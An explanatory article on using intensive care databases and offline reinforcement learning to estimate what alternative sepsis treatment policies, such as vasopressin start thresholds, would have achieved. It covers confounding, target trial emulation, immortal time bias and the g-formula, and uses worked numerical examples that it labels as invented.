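# Estimating what a different treatment policy would have led to, from intensive care records and offline reinforcement learning

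## Intensive care records, treatment policies and the problem of confounding

Staff in an intensive care unit (ICU) monitor and treat patients around the clock whose organs are failing or may soon fail. Computers record most of this care, including blood pressures, laboratory results, the rate of each drip and whether the patient left alive. Researchers use these records to estimate what would have happened if clinicians had followed a different rule, such as giving less fluid and starting drugs to raise blood pressure earlier. They draw on causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of treatments, and on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that looks for good rules for making long series of decisions.

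The surest way to compare two rules is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets which treatment, but trials cover only a small part of the decisions ICU clinicians make. In *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, Liu, See and colleagues (2020) cite an estimate that 9% of ICU treatment recommendations rest on randomised trials, and add that most critical care trials have had negative findings. Many patients are also too ill to enter a trial, whereas records exist for nearly every patient.

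### What an intensive care record holds

Much of this research uses MIMIC-III (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a database from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports a mean of 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements per hospital admission. Nurses verify heart rate, blood pressure and breathing rate about once an hour. The database also includes drugs and fluids, procedures such as dialysis, free-text notes, imaging reports, billing codes and the date of death. The median ICU stay is 2.1 days, and 11.5% of adult admissions end with a death in hospital.

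MIMIC-IV is the successor to MIMIC-III and comes from the same hospital. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024), in *MIMIC-IV*, include deaths up to a year after discharge and each patient's type of insurance. They deliberately did not clean the data, so implausible values may remain. The infusions table is useful for studying doses because it records the start, end, rate and amount of each drip, as Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) explain in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*. They also warn that the two databases overlap from 2008 to 2012 and share no patient identifiers, so a researcher who develops a rule on one and tests it on the other may be testing it partly on the same patients. Using a published subset of MIMIC-III that excludes the shared patients avoids this problem.

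The eICU database, which Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018) describe in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*, is a sample they drew from the archive of a service sold by Philips, the equipment maker, through which remote staff monitor ICU patients in many hospitals. The patients come from 208 hospitals, which adds variety, but the data are patchier. Only 152 of those hospitals have any entries in the table of drug infusions, and the separate medication table lists orders, which staff usually but not always carried out.

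AmsterdamUMCdb comes from the university hospital in Amsterdam and so adds data on European practice. The early version held 23,106 admissions. Elbers (2026), in *AmsterdamUMCdb*, presented a version more than three times as large, which the hospital has been releasing in stages.

| Database | Origin | Admissions from | Size | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | One hospital, Boston | 2001–2012 | 53,423 ICU stays, 38,597 adults | Johnson and colleagues |
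| MIMIC-IV, version 3.1 | The same hospital | 2008–2022 | 94,458 ICU stays, 65,366 patients | Johnson and colleagues |
| eICU | 208 hospitals, United States | 2014–2015 | 200,859 unit stays, 139,367 patients | Pollard and colleagues |
| AmsterdamUMCdb, 2026 version | Amsterdam UMC, Netherlands | 2003–2023 | About 78,000 admissions, 65,000 patients | Elbers |

Researchers have used these databases unevenly. Kallout, Lamer and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research*, found 1,307 clinical studies published up to August 2022, of which 905 used MIMIC-III, 196 used eICU and six used AmsterdamUMCdb. Much of what researchers have learned from open ICU data therefore reflects the practices of one Boston hospital. Only 22 of the 1,307 studies used reinforcement learning, but the review excluded theoretical work, so it probably misses many methods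 papers.

### Sepsis and its treatment

Sepsis is the running example. In the current international guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) define it as life-threatening organ dysfunction due to infection, and estimate about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. Septic shock is the more dangerous form, in which the circulation also fails.

To find such patients in a database, a researcher needs criteria that a program can apply. *Sepsis-3 criteria in AmsterdamUMCdb* sets out the usual ones. Sepsis means a suspected or documented infection together with a rise of at least 2 points on the SOFA score, which grades the failure of six organ systems. Septic shock also requires treatment with vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure, and a blood lactate above 2 mmol/L. (Lactate tends to build up when tissues get too little oxygen.)

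In sepsis, the blood vessels widen and leak, so blood pressure drops and the organs may receive too little blood. Clinicians raise the pressure mainly by running salt solutions, called crystalloids, into a vein to refill the circulation, or by tightening the vessels with a vasopressor. Norepinephrine is the standard vasopressor, and vasopressin, a hormone that acts on different receptors, is the usual second drug. Fluids and vasopressors can both do harm. Excess fluid collects in the lungs and other tissues, while high doses of vasopressors can strain the heart and cut the blood supply to the gut or the fingers.

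How much of each to give, and when, is only partly settled. SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), from the Society of Critical Care Medicine, list the recommendations with the certainty of the evidence behind each:

- For patients in shock or with poor blood flow to the organs, the panel suggests at least 30 mL of crystalloid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or 2.4 litres for someone who weighs 80 kg. Certainty: low.
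- For septic shock it recommends an initial target of 65 mm Hg for mean arterial pressure (moderate certainty), with a slightly lower range suggested for patients aged 65 or over.
- Norepinephrine comes first. The panel suggests adding vasopressin for patients on "escalating doses" of it, and the recommendation names no dose.
- If blood flow to the organs is still poor after the first 30 mL/kg, the panel suggests either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid, depending on the patient and the hospital. Certainty: low.

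Prescott and colleagues reserve the word "suggest" for conditional recommendations. Most patients would want these followed, but a substantial proportion would not, and further research may change them. So after the first few hours, when a patient has had the standard fluid and is not improving, the guideline leaves most of the dosing to the clinician's judgement.

Doctors in intensive care must decide repeatedly how to treat low blood pressure. Suppose a patient's pressure drops at two in the morning. The doctor can give another half litre of fluid or increase the norepinephrine. The fluid may raise the pressure by three but build up in the lungs by six, which changes the treatments that are sensible later that morning. Whether the patient survives becomes clear only days or weeks later, after dozens of such decisions, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered. Doctors also treat similar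 patients differently, and the records are worth studying because this variation makes it possible to compare treatments.

### Policies, trajectories and value

A *policy* is a rule that specifies which treatment to give, or the probability of giving each treatment, in each patient condition. Liu and colleagues liken it to a clinical protocol, though a policy can use far more detail about the individual patient. A policy can be as simple as "add vasopressin as soon as norepinephrine passes a certain dose" or as complicated as a neural network that computes a dose from forty measurements.

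The *behaviour policy* is how the clinicians in the records actually treated patients. It reflects many people's habits and nobody wrote it down, so researchers have to estimate it, for example by working out how often patients in a given condition received more fluid. The *target policy* is one that clinicians did not follow but whose results researchers want to know.

A *trajectory* is one patient's recorded sequence of conditions, treatments and outcome. In reinforcement learning, the *state* is the summary of the patient at a time step, the *action* is the treatment given then, and the *reward* is a number that scores the result. The *value* of a policy is the average total reward that patients would get under it. If the reward is 1 for a patient who survives and 0 for one who dies, the value is the share of patients who would survive under the policy.

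Causal inference adds the *potential outcome*, the outcome a patient would have had under a particular treatment or policy, whether or not the patient received it. A patient who received four litres of fluid also has a potential outcome under two litres, but the records don't contain it.

Three kinds of method will recur:

- *Offline reinforcement learning* searches for the policy with the highest value using only a fixed set of past records, as in the AI Clinician, a well-known system for dosing fluids and vasopressors in sepsis. Ordinary reinforcement learning improves by trial and error, but a program that learns from old charts can try nothing, and it has no data on what follows a treatment that no clinician gave.
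- *Imitation learning* fits a model that reproduces the decisions found in the records, or the goals behind them. Its aim is to match the clinicians, so on its own it gives little reason to expect better care than theirs.
- *Off-policy evaluation* estimates the value of a target policy from records made under another policy. With it a researcher can put a number on a new dosing rule before any patient receives care under that rule.

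Liu and colleagues describe a study in which Weng and others used hourly data on 5,565 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III to learn a target range of blood glucose for each patient and hour. The researchers scored survival to 90 days as +100 and death as −100. They then simulated how patients would fare under the learned targets and converted the resulting values into death rates. They estimated that 90-day mortality would fall from 31% to 24.7% if physicians kept glucose in the recommended range. But patients whose glucose stays in a good range may also have been less ill to begin with, in which case some of the apparent benefit would not be due to glucose control.

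### Three meanings of "what if"

A question such as "what if clinicians had followed another policy?" can ask for quite different things.

Researchers can estimate the average result if all patients had received care under the other policy. A hospital choosing a protocol needs this average, and the 24.7% in the glucose study is an example.

We can also estimate a policy's result for one type of patient, such as people over 70 with heart failure. A policy that does well on average may do badly for them, and the doctor admitting the next such patient cares more about the result for that type than about the average. However, there are less data for this estimate because fewer patients in the records fit the description.

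The question can also be about one patient whose outcome is known. For example, if a woman received four litres of fluid and died, would she have lived with two? This is harder to answer than a question about patients like her, because her death is itself evidence about her. She may have been frailer than others who looked the same on the chart. A randomised trial does not settle the question, since no one can treat the same patient both ways and compare the outcomes.

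### How confounding can reverse the answer

*Confounding* is the distortion that arises when some factor influences both the treatment chosen and the outcome. In intensive care, that factor is usually how ill the patient was. An invented example with 200 patients and a single yes-or-no treatment is enough to show the distortion.

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
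|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

In each row above the bottom one, treated patients died less often than untreated patients. The bottom row makes the treatment look harmful, with 33% of treated patients dying against 18% of the untreated, because doctors gave it mostly to severe patients, who were more likely to die with or without it.

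One remedy is *standardisation*. Take the death rate within each severity group, then average the rates using each group's share of all the patients, which here is one half:

- everyone treated: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%
- no one treated: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%

The crude comparison made the treatment look 15 percentage points worse than no treatment. After standardisation it is 7.5 points better.

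"Treat everyone" and "treat no one" are two target policies. The doctors' behaviour policy was to treat 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. Under that policy, 51 of the 200 patients died (25.5%), a figure that needs no adjustment because it was observed directly. The expected number of deaths under "treat everyone" is 45, so the doctors in this example could have prevented about six deaths by treating all 200 patients.

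We can also use the table to answer the question about types of patient, since treatment lowers the risk of death from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. We can learn much less from it about whether treatment would have saved a particular patient, such as one of the ten severe patients who died untreated. Treatment might save a fifth of such patients and harm nobody, or it might save all of them and kill others who would have lived without it. Either way, 40% of treated severe patients die, so the table is consistent with both possibilities.

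This arithmetic relies on the severity column. It also relies on treated and untreated patients within a row being alike in every other respect that matters, which is roughly what statisticians mean by no unmeasured confounding. If nobody had charted severity, the researcher would have only the bottom row, with 33 deaths among 100 treated patients and 18 among 100 untreated. A second hospital could produce the same charts if all its patients were equally ill, its doctors decided whom to treat by tossing a coin, and the treatment really did raise the risk of death from 18% to 33%. No statistical method could tell from these charts alone whether the treatment saves lives, as in the first hospital, or causes deaths, as in the second. Data from more patients would only make the estimates of 33% and 18% more precise.

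Real ICU records are much better than that bottom row, because they contain lactate, blood pressure, organ function and many other measures related to severity, all of which a researcher can adjust for. Confounding can remain when clinicians act on signs that they do not chart, or chart only in prose. For example, SCCM guidance allows clinicians to start vasopressors at once, alongside fluid, in unstable shock. It tells them to recognise unstable shock by physical examination, from signs that include mottled skin and an ashen appearance. These signs influence treatment and very likely predict death as well. A doctor in one of the eICU hospitals may have typed them into a free-text note, but Pollard and colleagues had to remove those notes to protect patients' privacy.

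## Stating the question and the assumptions that make it answerable

The sepsis guideline doesn't specify a norepinephrine dose at which to add vasopressin, so two doctors can both follow it and still start vasopressin hours apart. Prescott and colleagues asked the guideline's panel members about their own practice, and 85.1% said they add vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose keeps rising. These members start it at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.3 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min), and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.2 to 0.5.

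SCCM lists moderate certainty for the advice to add vasopressin, but the trials behind it addressed whether to add the drug and don't settle when to start it. Prescott and colleagues pooled nine of these trials, with 1,439 patients, and found that adding vasopressin probably lowers mortality compared with raising norepinephrine alone. The risk ratio was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.01), so the data are compatible with no effect. The panel wants further study of the norepinephrine dose and the stage of illness at which to add vasopressin.

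To estimate what such advice would have led to, a researcher has to replace it with rules precise enough for a program to apply to a chart. In the example here, one rule is to start vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reaches 0.1 µg/kg/min, and the other is to wait until it reaches 0.4. For an 80 kg patient, these thresholds are 8 and 32 micrograms a minute.

### Writing the target trial

The usual way to make the question precise is to write the protocol of the randomised trial that would answer it, called the *target trial*, and then to analyse the records so that they mimic that trial. Hernán, Dahabreh and colleagues (2025), in *The Target Trial Framework for Causal Inference From Observational Data*, present these as the two steps of a general framework. Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, list seven parts that the protocol needs. In 2025 the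 framework also acquired a reporting standard, the TARGET statement, which Cashin, Hansford and colleagues set out in *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*. Its 21-item checklist pairs each part of the protocol with an account of how the researchers reproduced it in the data. For the two vasopressin rules, the pairing might look like this:

| Part | Target trial | In the records |
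|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults with septic shock whose norepinephrine reaches 0.1 for the first time and who have not had vasopressin | Sepsis-3 criteria, plus the table of infusions |
| Strategies | Start vasopressin at a fixed 1.8 units an hour within two hours of norepinephrine reaching 0.1, or within two hours of its reaching 0.4. In both arms, adjust norepinephrine to a mean arterial pressure of 65 mm Hg | Start times and rates of both drips, charted blood pressure |
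| Assignment | By chance, with doctors aware of the arm | Adjustment for how ill patients were at the start |
| Follow-up | From the moment norepinephrine reaches 0.1 until death or day 28 | The same |
| Outcome | Death from any cause by day 28 | Date of death |
| Contrast | Mortality if everyone followed the 0.1 rule, against mortality if everyone followed the 0.4 rule | The same |
| Analysis | Compare the arms, correcting for patients who leave their assigned strategy | The same correction, plus the adjustment for severity |

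Follow-up starts when the norepinephrine dose first reaches 0.1, because that is when the two rules begin to differ. Trialists call the start of follow-up *time zero*. Patients who never reach that dose would receive the same care under either rule, so excluding them loses no information about the difference between the rules.

Everything that makes a patient eligible has to be recorded in the chart by time zero. Suppose the lactate result that completes the diagnosis of septic shock comes back six hours after time zero. An analyst who includes that patient from time zero is selecting partly on survival, because a patient who died in the fifth hour would not have qualified.

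No analysis of patients' charts can mimic a blinded trial, because the doctors knew which drugs they were giving. Hernán and Robins therefore recommend aiming for a pragmatic trial, run under ordinary conditions of care. Death is a suitable outcome because a doctor's opinion of the treatment has little influence on whether a death gets recorded. Hernán and Robins expect researchers to revise the protocol several times as they learn what the data can support, and to end up with the feasible trial closest to the ideal one. For instance, a researcher who wanted to enrol only patients with mottled skin would have to drop that criterion if the database had no clinical notes.

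### Grace periods and copied patients

The protocol allows two hours to start vasopressin after a patient reaches 0.1, because someone has to notice the new pump setting, write the order and prepare the infusion. During this *grace period*, a patient who has not yet received vasopressin is complying with both rules, so the analyst has to decide which arm the patient belongs to.

Hernán, Sauer and colleagues (2016), in *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries*, discuss the same problem for epoetin, a drug for anaemia. They compare a rule that starts the drug when haemoglobin drops below 10 g/dL with one that starts it below 11. At time zero everyone's haemoglobin is above 11, so every patient's record fits both rules. One of their solutions is to put a copy of every patient in each arm and remove (*censor*) a copy as soon as the patient's care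 stops matching that arm's rule.

Here are four invented patients whose norepinephrine all reached 0.1 at 02:00:

| Patient | Course | Copy under the 0.1 rule | Copy under the 0.4 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Vasopressin at 03:30, with norepinephrine at 0.2 | Stays | Removed at 03:30 |
| B | Norepinephrine never passes 0.15, no vasopressin | Removed at 04:00 | Stays |
| C | Dies at 03:00 with norepinephrine at 0.3, no vasopressin | Death counts | Death counts |
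| D | Norepinephrine reaches 0.4 at 03:15, vasopressin at 03:40 | Stays | Stays |

Without the copying, an analyst might put patient C only in the 0.4 arm because C never received vasopressin. The analyst would then do the same with everyone else who died that early without the drug, and the 0.1 rule would look safer than it is.

Removing copies introduces its own bias. Doctors are more likely to start vasopressin early in patients who are getting worse, so the 0.4 arm loses its sickest members and the outcomes of those who remain are misleadingly good. Giving extra weight to the remaining copies that resemble the lost ones corrects for this. If ten copies have the same recent blood pressure, lactate and organ function, and four are removed, each of the remaining six counts as 10/6, or about 1.7 copies. This works only if the chart contains the reasons copies were removed.

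### Immortal time

Much simpler analyses are common, and they can go badly wrong even without confounding. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients reach 0.1 at the same hour, and vasopressin has no effect on any of them. Doctors use coin tosses to assign half of the patients to start the drug twelve hours later. In each group of 500, 50 patients die during those twelve hours, and 90 of the remaining 450 die by day 28.

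| How the analyst sorts patients | Mortality with vasopressin | Mortality without |
|---|---|---|
| By the plan at time zero | 140 of 500 (28%) | 140 of 500 (28%) |
| By whether they received the drug | 90 of 450 (20%) | 190 of 550 (34.5%) |
| The same, leaving out the 50 who died while waiting for it | 90 of 450 (20%) | 140 of 500 (28%) |

When patients are grouped by the treatment they received, a useless drug appears to lower mortality by 14.5 percentage points. Patients had to survive twelve hours to count as treated, so nobody in the treated group could die in that time. Statisticians call this *immortal time bias*. Excluding the patients who died while waiting only reduces the error to 8 points. Hernán, Sauer and colleagues illustrate the bias with an analyst who defines aspirin users as people who filled at least three prescriptions. If that takes a year, every "user" must have survived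 the year.

Grouping patients by their norepinephrine dose when they started vasopressin creates another problem. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) appraises a study by Sacha and colleagues of 1,409 patients from MIMIC-IV and eICU. Patients who started vasopressin at 28 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute had nearly double the odds of death of those who started at 9. For someone who weighs 80 kg, these doses are about 0.35 and 0.11 µg/kg/min, close to the two thresholds. However, the comparison does not establish that the 0.1 rule would nearly halve the odds of dying.

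That conclusion would not follow. Under the 0.4 rule, a patient whose norepinephrine dose rises to 0.2 and then falls never receives vasopressin. Waiting works out best for these patients, but any comparison among people who started vasopressin leaves them out. Patients who started it at a high norepinephrine dose were also sicker by then. Rimawi takes the result as evidence about severity, because the time from the onset of shock to the start of vasopressin had no significant association with death once Sacha and colleagues had adjusted for norepinephrine dose and lactate.

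Starting follow-up too late causes a different bias. If an analyst compares patients who are already on vasopressin 24 hours after admission with patients who are not, the comparison misses every death in the first day. Hernán and Robins give a real example from hormone therapy. Estrogen plus progestin raised the risk of coronary heart disease soon after women started it, but observational studies failed to detect this, possibly because they compared current users with women who had never taken it. Many current users had started months or years before, so the women most susceptible to the early harm were underrepresented among them.

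### Issuing a guideline and following it

The target trial above compares what would happen if every patient received care under one rule or the other. Issuing the rule in a hospital would have a different effect, because some doctors would ignore it and others already practised that way. Trialists likewise distinguish the *intention-to-treat effect*, the effect of assigning patients to a strategy, from the *per-protocol effect*, the effect of following it. As Hernán and Robins point out, the intention-to-treat effect can't be estimated when patients are copied into both arms, because the two arms then contain the same people at the start.

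The two effects can differ substantially. Suppose the 0.1 rule lowers mortality by 4 percentage points among patients whose care it changes. If 30% of patients already received such care and the share rises to 60% after the hospital issues the rule, care changes only for the additional 30%, and overall mortality falls by about 1.2 points. Issuing the rule can also have a larger effect than this, for instance if the new order form leads nurses to check blood pressure more often.

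Prescott and colleagues cite two trials of putting sepsis procedures into practice. In one, with 872 patients, emergency departments introduced a bundle of steps for the first hour of care. Patients received antibiotics 73 minutes sooner, but the effect on mortality was uncertain (adjusted risk ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.39). The other, SCREEN, with 60,055 patients, tested an electronic alert together with staff education and feedback, and found lower in-hospital mortality at 90 days (0.85, 0.77 to 0.93). Neither result shows the effect of any single treatment on the patients who received it. VASSPR, a trial of the 0.1 and 0.4 thresholds, also randomised a recommendation, and the University of Aberdeen lists its intervention as behavioural change among professionals.

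Records made before anyone issued the rule can be used to estimate the effect of following it, but estimating how many doctors would comply requires other evidence.

An apparently quicker approach is to find a hospital that already has a protocol and compare the patients for whom staff followed it with the rest. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, November 2026) made this comparison at a hospital where the protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min and to withhold it at lower doses. Among 155 patients with septic shock admitted in 2023, staff followed the protocol for 98, of whom 30 died (30.6%), and departed from it for 57, of whom 30 died (52.6%). After adjustment for organ failure, heart disease, vascular disease, mechanical ventilation and a score for the drugs supporting the circulation, the odds of death were 2.27 times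 as high when staff had departed from the protocol (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 4.85).

The odds ratio doesn't measure the protocol's effect, partly because the two groups differed in how ill they became. The study's percentages imply that 19 of the 57 departures were early starts and that the other 38 patients reached 0.25 without getting vasopressin. Since 54 patients received the drug, 35 of the 98 "adherent" patients must have started it at 0.25 or above. The other 63 counted as adherent because their norepinephrine stayed below 0.25 and nobody started vasopressin. So nearly two thirds of the adherent group never became ill enough to need the drug under the protocol, while at least two thirds of the other group did. Adjusting for severity scores reduces this difference, but five variables are unlikely to remove it.

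A patient who reaches 0.25 and dies before the infusion is ready is counted as departing from the policy, which again introduces immortal time bias. Doctors may also have withheld vasopressin from some of the 38 patients because they believed those patients were beyond help.

Even with perfect adjustment, the comparison would have no clear meaning, because "depart from the protocol" isn't a policy a hospital could adopt. The 57 departures combine patients who got the drug too soon with patients who never got it. The study also can't show what issuing the protocol achieved, because it has no comparison group from a time or place without a protocol. De Nadal warns about residual confounding, confounding by indication and time-dependent bias, and draws no causal conclusion.

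### The three assumptions in formal terms

Three assumptions connect the target trial to the records. To state them exactly, let L₀ be what the chart shows at time zero, A₀ the first treatment decision, L₁ the patient's condition some hours later, and A₁ the second decision. Y is 1 if the patient dies by day 28 and 0 otherwise.

A policy g assigns a treatment to each history. It assigns a₀ based on L₀, and then a₁ based on L₀, a₀ and L₁. Yᵍ is the potential outcome under that policy. We want E[Yᵍ], the average of Yᵍ, which is the mortality if everyone had received care under g.

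- *Consistency:* if A₀ = a₀ and A₁ = a₁, then Y = Yᵍ. When a patient's actual care matched the policy, the recorded outcome is the outcome under the policy.
- *Positivity:* Pr(A₀ = a₀ | L₀) > 0 and Pr(A₁ = a₁ | L₀, A₀ = a₀, L₁) > 0, for every history that can arise under g. Whatever the policy requires, doctors sometimes did it for patients with that history.
- *No unmeasured confounding:* Yᵍ is independent of A₀ given L₀, and independent of A₁ given L₀, A₀ = a₀ and L₁. Among patients with the same charted history, those who received a treatment and those who did not would have fared equally well on average under the policy.

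In a real trial, randomisation guarantees the last of these only for the initial assignment. If patients leave their assigned strategy, estimating the effect of following it requires the same assumption for each later decision, as Cashin and colleagues note.

### The g-formula for two time steps

With these assumptions we can calculate E[Yᵍ] from quantities in the records. In the derivation, we narrow the patients down in stages to those whose care matched the policy, and check at each stage that the average has not changed.

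1. Split the patients by their initial condition. E[Yᵍ] is the average of E[Yᵍ | l₀] over all values l₀, each weighted by its frequency Pr(l₀).
2. Within each group, keep only the patients who received a₀. Positivity means there are some, and without unmeasured confounding their average under the policy is the same as the whole group's, so E[Yᵍ | l₀] = E[Yᵍ | l₀, a₀].
3. Split these patients by their later condition, weighting each value l₁ by Pr(l₁ | l₀, a₀).
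4. Keep only those who then received a₁. By the same reasoning as in step 2, E[Yᵍ | l₀, a₀, l₁] = E[Yᵍ | l₀, a₀, l₁, a₁].
5. The remaining patients followed the policy at both steps. By consistency, their recorded outcome Y can replace Yᵍ.

Putting the steps together gives

E[Yᵍ] = Σ Pr(l₀) × Pr(l₁ | l₀, a₀) × E[Y | l₀, a₀, l₁, a₁],

where the sum runs over all values of l₀ and l₁. This is the *g-formula*, which the statistician James Robins introduced in 1986. It extends standardisation, the averaging over severity groups in the 200-patient example, to a series of decisions. A longer stay adds one factor for each further step. With dozens of measurements and many steps the groups become too small to count, so researchers usually fit a model for each factor and simulate patients forward under the policy.

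In an invented example, 1,000 patients look the same at time zero and receive no vasopressin at first, so L₀ drops out of the formula and a₀ is "no treatment". Some hours later, 40% have developed high lactate, and doctors treat three quarters of that group.

| Lactate | Later treatment | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Vasopressin | 300 | 105 (35%) |
| High | None | 100 | 45 (45%) |
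| Low | None | 600 | 60 (10%) |

The two policies differ only in what they require when lactate is high:

- "treat if high": 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 10% = 14% + 6% = 20%
- "never treat": 0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 10% = 18% + 6% = 24%

Under the doctors' behaviour policy, 210 of the 1,000 patients (21%) died. This rate falls between the two results, as expected, because the doctors treated most but not all of the patients with high lactate.

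### Why ordinary regression fails

A more familiar approach is to fit a regression that models the risk of death as a weighted sum of the treatments and the patient's characteristics, and to interpret each treatment's weight, or coefficient, as its effect. When treatment decisions are repeated, this can fail whether or not the regression includes lactate.

We first compare patients without adjusting for lactate. Of the 300 treated patients, 105 died (35%), compared with 105 of the 700 untreated patients (15%). Vasopressin therefore seems to raise mortality by 20 points, even though in the only group in which any patients received it, mortality was 10 points lower with the drug than without it. This is the same confounding as in the earlier example, and the obvious fix is to add lactate to the regression.

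Suppose the records also contain patients who got vasopressin at time zero, and that lactate turned high in only 20% of them. For each combination of lactate level and later treatment, they died at the rates in the table. If doctors treat early and then continue only when lactate is high, mortality is 0.2 × 35% + 0.8 × 10% = 15%. Without the early treatment it is 20%, so early treatment prevents five deaths per hundred patients.

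A regression that includes lactate misses this benefit entirely. It compares patients with the same lactate and the same later treatment, and those patients die at the same rate whether or not they received early vasopressin. Early vasopressin worked by keeping lactate down, so holding lactate fixed removes that effect.

Lactate is a confounder for the second treatment decision and a result of the first. Omitting it from the analysis therefore biases the estimated effect of the later treatment, while including it biases that of the early treatment. The g-formula avoids both errors by averaging the death rates within each lactate group over the mix of high and low lactate that each policy would produce. That mix is 40% high and 60% low without early treatment, and 20% high and 80% low with it. A regression can still supply the death rates, but it is a mistake to treat a single coefficient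 as the effect of a policy.

Holding lactate fixed can also create a difference in frailty between treated and untreated patients. Suppose half the patients are frail, but frailty isn't charted and doesn't influence treatment decisions. Without early vasopressin, lactate turns high in 60% of frail patients and 20% of robust ones. With early vasopressin, it turns high in 40% of frail patients and no robust ones. The overall shares are still 40% without early treatment and 20% with it. But among patients with high lactate, 75% of those who went without early treatment are frail, compared with 100% of those who had it. A regression that compares these two groups makes early vasopressin look worse than it is.

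The vasopressin thresholds have the same structure. Vasopressin raises blood pressure, which lets doctors turn norepinephrine down, and the norepinephrine dose influences what they do next. Hernán and Robins conclude that in such settings researchers generally need the g-formula or a related method, together called *g-methods*, even if they have measured every confounder and specified every model correctly.

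### What the records can and cannot check

Consistency depends on how precisely the protocol defines the treatment. The infusion table shows whether vasopressin ran at a fixed 1.8 units an hour or at some other rate, so an analyst can count the versions of "start vasopressin" in the records and compare their results. The thresholds are a subtler problem because doctors also control the norepinephrine dose. A doctor who dislikes the 0.1 rule could hold norepinephrine at 0.09 and give another litre of fluid. The protocol therefore has to specify a blood pressure target as well, and the charted pressures show how closely doctors kept to it. The charts don't show whether patients who received vasopressin also got closer attention that nobody wrote down, or whether doctors would handle norepinephrine the same way once the threshold was official.

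The analyst can check positivity by counting the patients who received each treatment. In the example, 100 of the 400 patients with high lactate went untreated. If doctors had treated all 400, the records would contain no figure to put in place of the 45%, and the mortality under "never treat" would be a guess. In practice, the 0.1 rule is the harder of the two to study because relatively few patients start vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose near 0.1 µg/kg/min. Prescott and colleagues cite an observational study in which the median norepinephrine dose at the start of vasopressin was 0.37 µg/kg/min, with the middle half of starts between 0.17 and 0.69, so only about a quarter came at doses below 0.17.

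Counting becomes less informative as the description of the patient gets more detailed. Twenty yes-or-no items produce more than a million combinations, over ten times the number of ICU stays in MIMIC-IV, so most combinations contain no patients. An empty group may mean that doctors would never treat such a patient that way, or only that no such patient happened to be admitted, and we can't tell which from the data alone. In either case, a model will produce a number for the empty group by extrapolating from patients who differ in some respect.

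The records are least informative about the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. An analyst can check that treated and untreated patients have similar lactate, age and blood pressure after adjustment, but this check covers only the measurements in the chart. As Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) stress in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, statistics alone cannot verify that researchers have measured every confounder, and the assumption has to be justified by clinical knowledge. Indirect tests, such as looking for an apparent effect on an outcome that the drug cannot influence, can suggest unmeasured confounding but cannot rule it out.

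In the example, the answer for "never treat" depends on why doctors left 100 patients with high lactate untreated. Those patients may have looked better at the bedside than their charts suggest, with warm skin and a clear head. In that case, more than 45% of the 300 treated patients would have died without vasopressin. If 55% would have died, the true mortality under "never treat" is 27%. Or the doctors may have held back because the 100 patients were already dying, and only 35% of the treated patients would have died without the drug. The true mortality is then 21%, and the drug did nothing for the patients who received it. The table of counts is the same in both cases, so the g-formula gives 24% for "never treat" each time.

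## Turning hospital records into states, actions and rewards

The g-formula example had one measurement and two treatment decisions. A real ICU stay has thousands of measurements and no ready-made list of decisions, because a nurse can change a drip at any minute. Researchers who want to use reinforcement learning first convert each stay into a series of steps, usually in the form of a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP has five parts:

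- the states s
- the actions a
- the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s
- the rewards r
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight

With discounting, the total reward of a trajectory is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Each part of the MDP involves choices that the records don't settle. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, made theirs as follows, using MIMIC-III:

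| Choice | Sun and Tang's version |
|---|---|
| Patients | Adults who met the Sepsis-3 criteria, first ICU stay of each hospital admission: 18,377 stays, 5.9% ending in death |
| Period | Up to 28 hours before the onset of sepsis to 52 hours after it |
| Time step | 1, 2, 4 or 8 hours |
| State | 128 numbers that a neural network computes from 38 features and the earlier treatments |
| Actions | Five levels of fluid combined with five levels of vasopressor, 25 in all |
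| Reward | 100 for survival, 0 otherwise |

The choice of patients and period raises the same problem as choosing time zero in a target trial. Twenty-eight hours before onset, nobody knew that the patient would develop sepsis, and a patient who died before onset never entered the data. A policy learned partly from that period is meant for patients doctors can't yet identify. Sun and Tang also dropped stays of less than eight hours so that all four step sizes would cover the same patients. They acknowledge that this may introduce selection bias, since it removes the fastest deaths and recoveries.

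### What the state has to include

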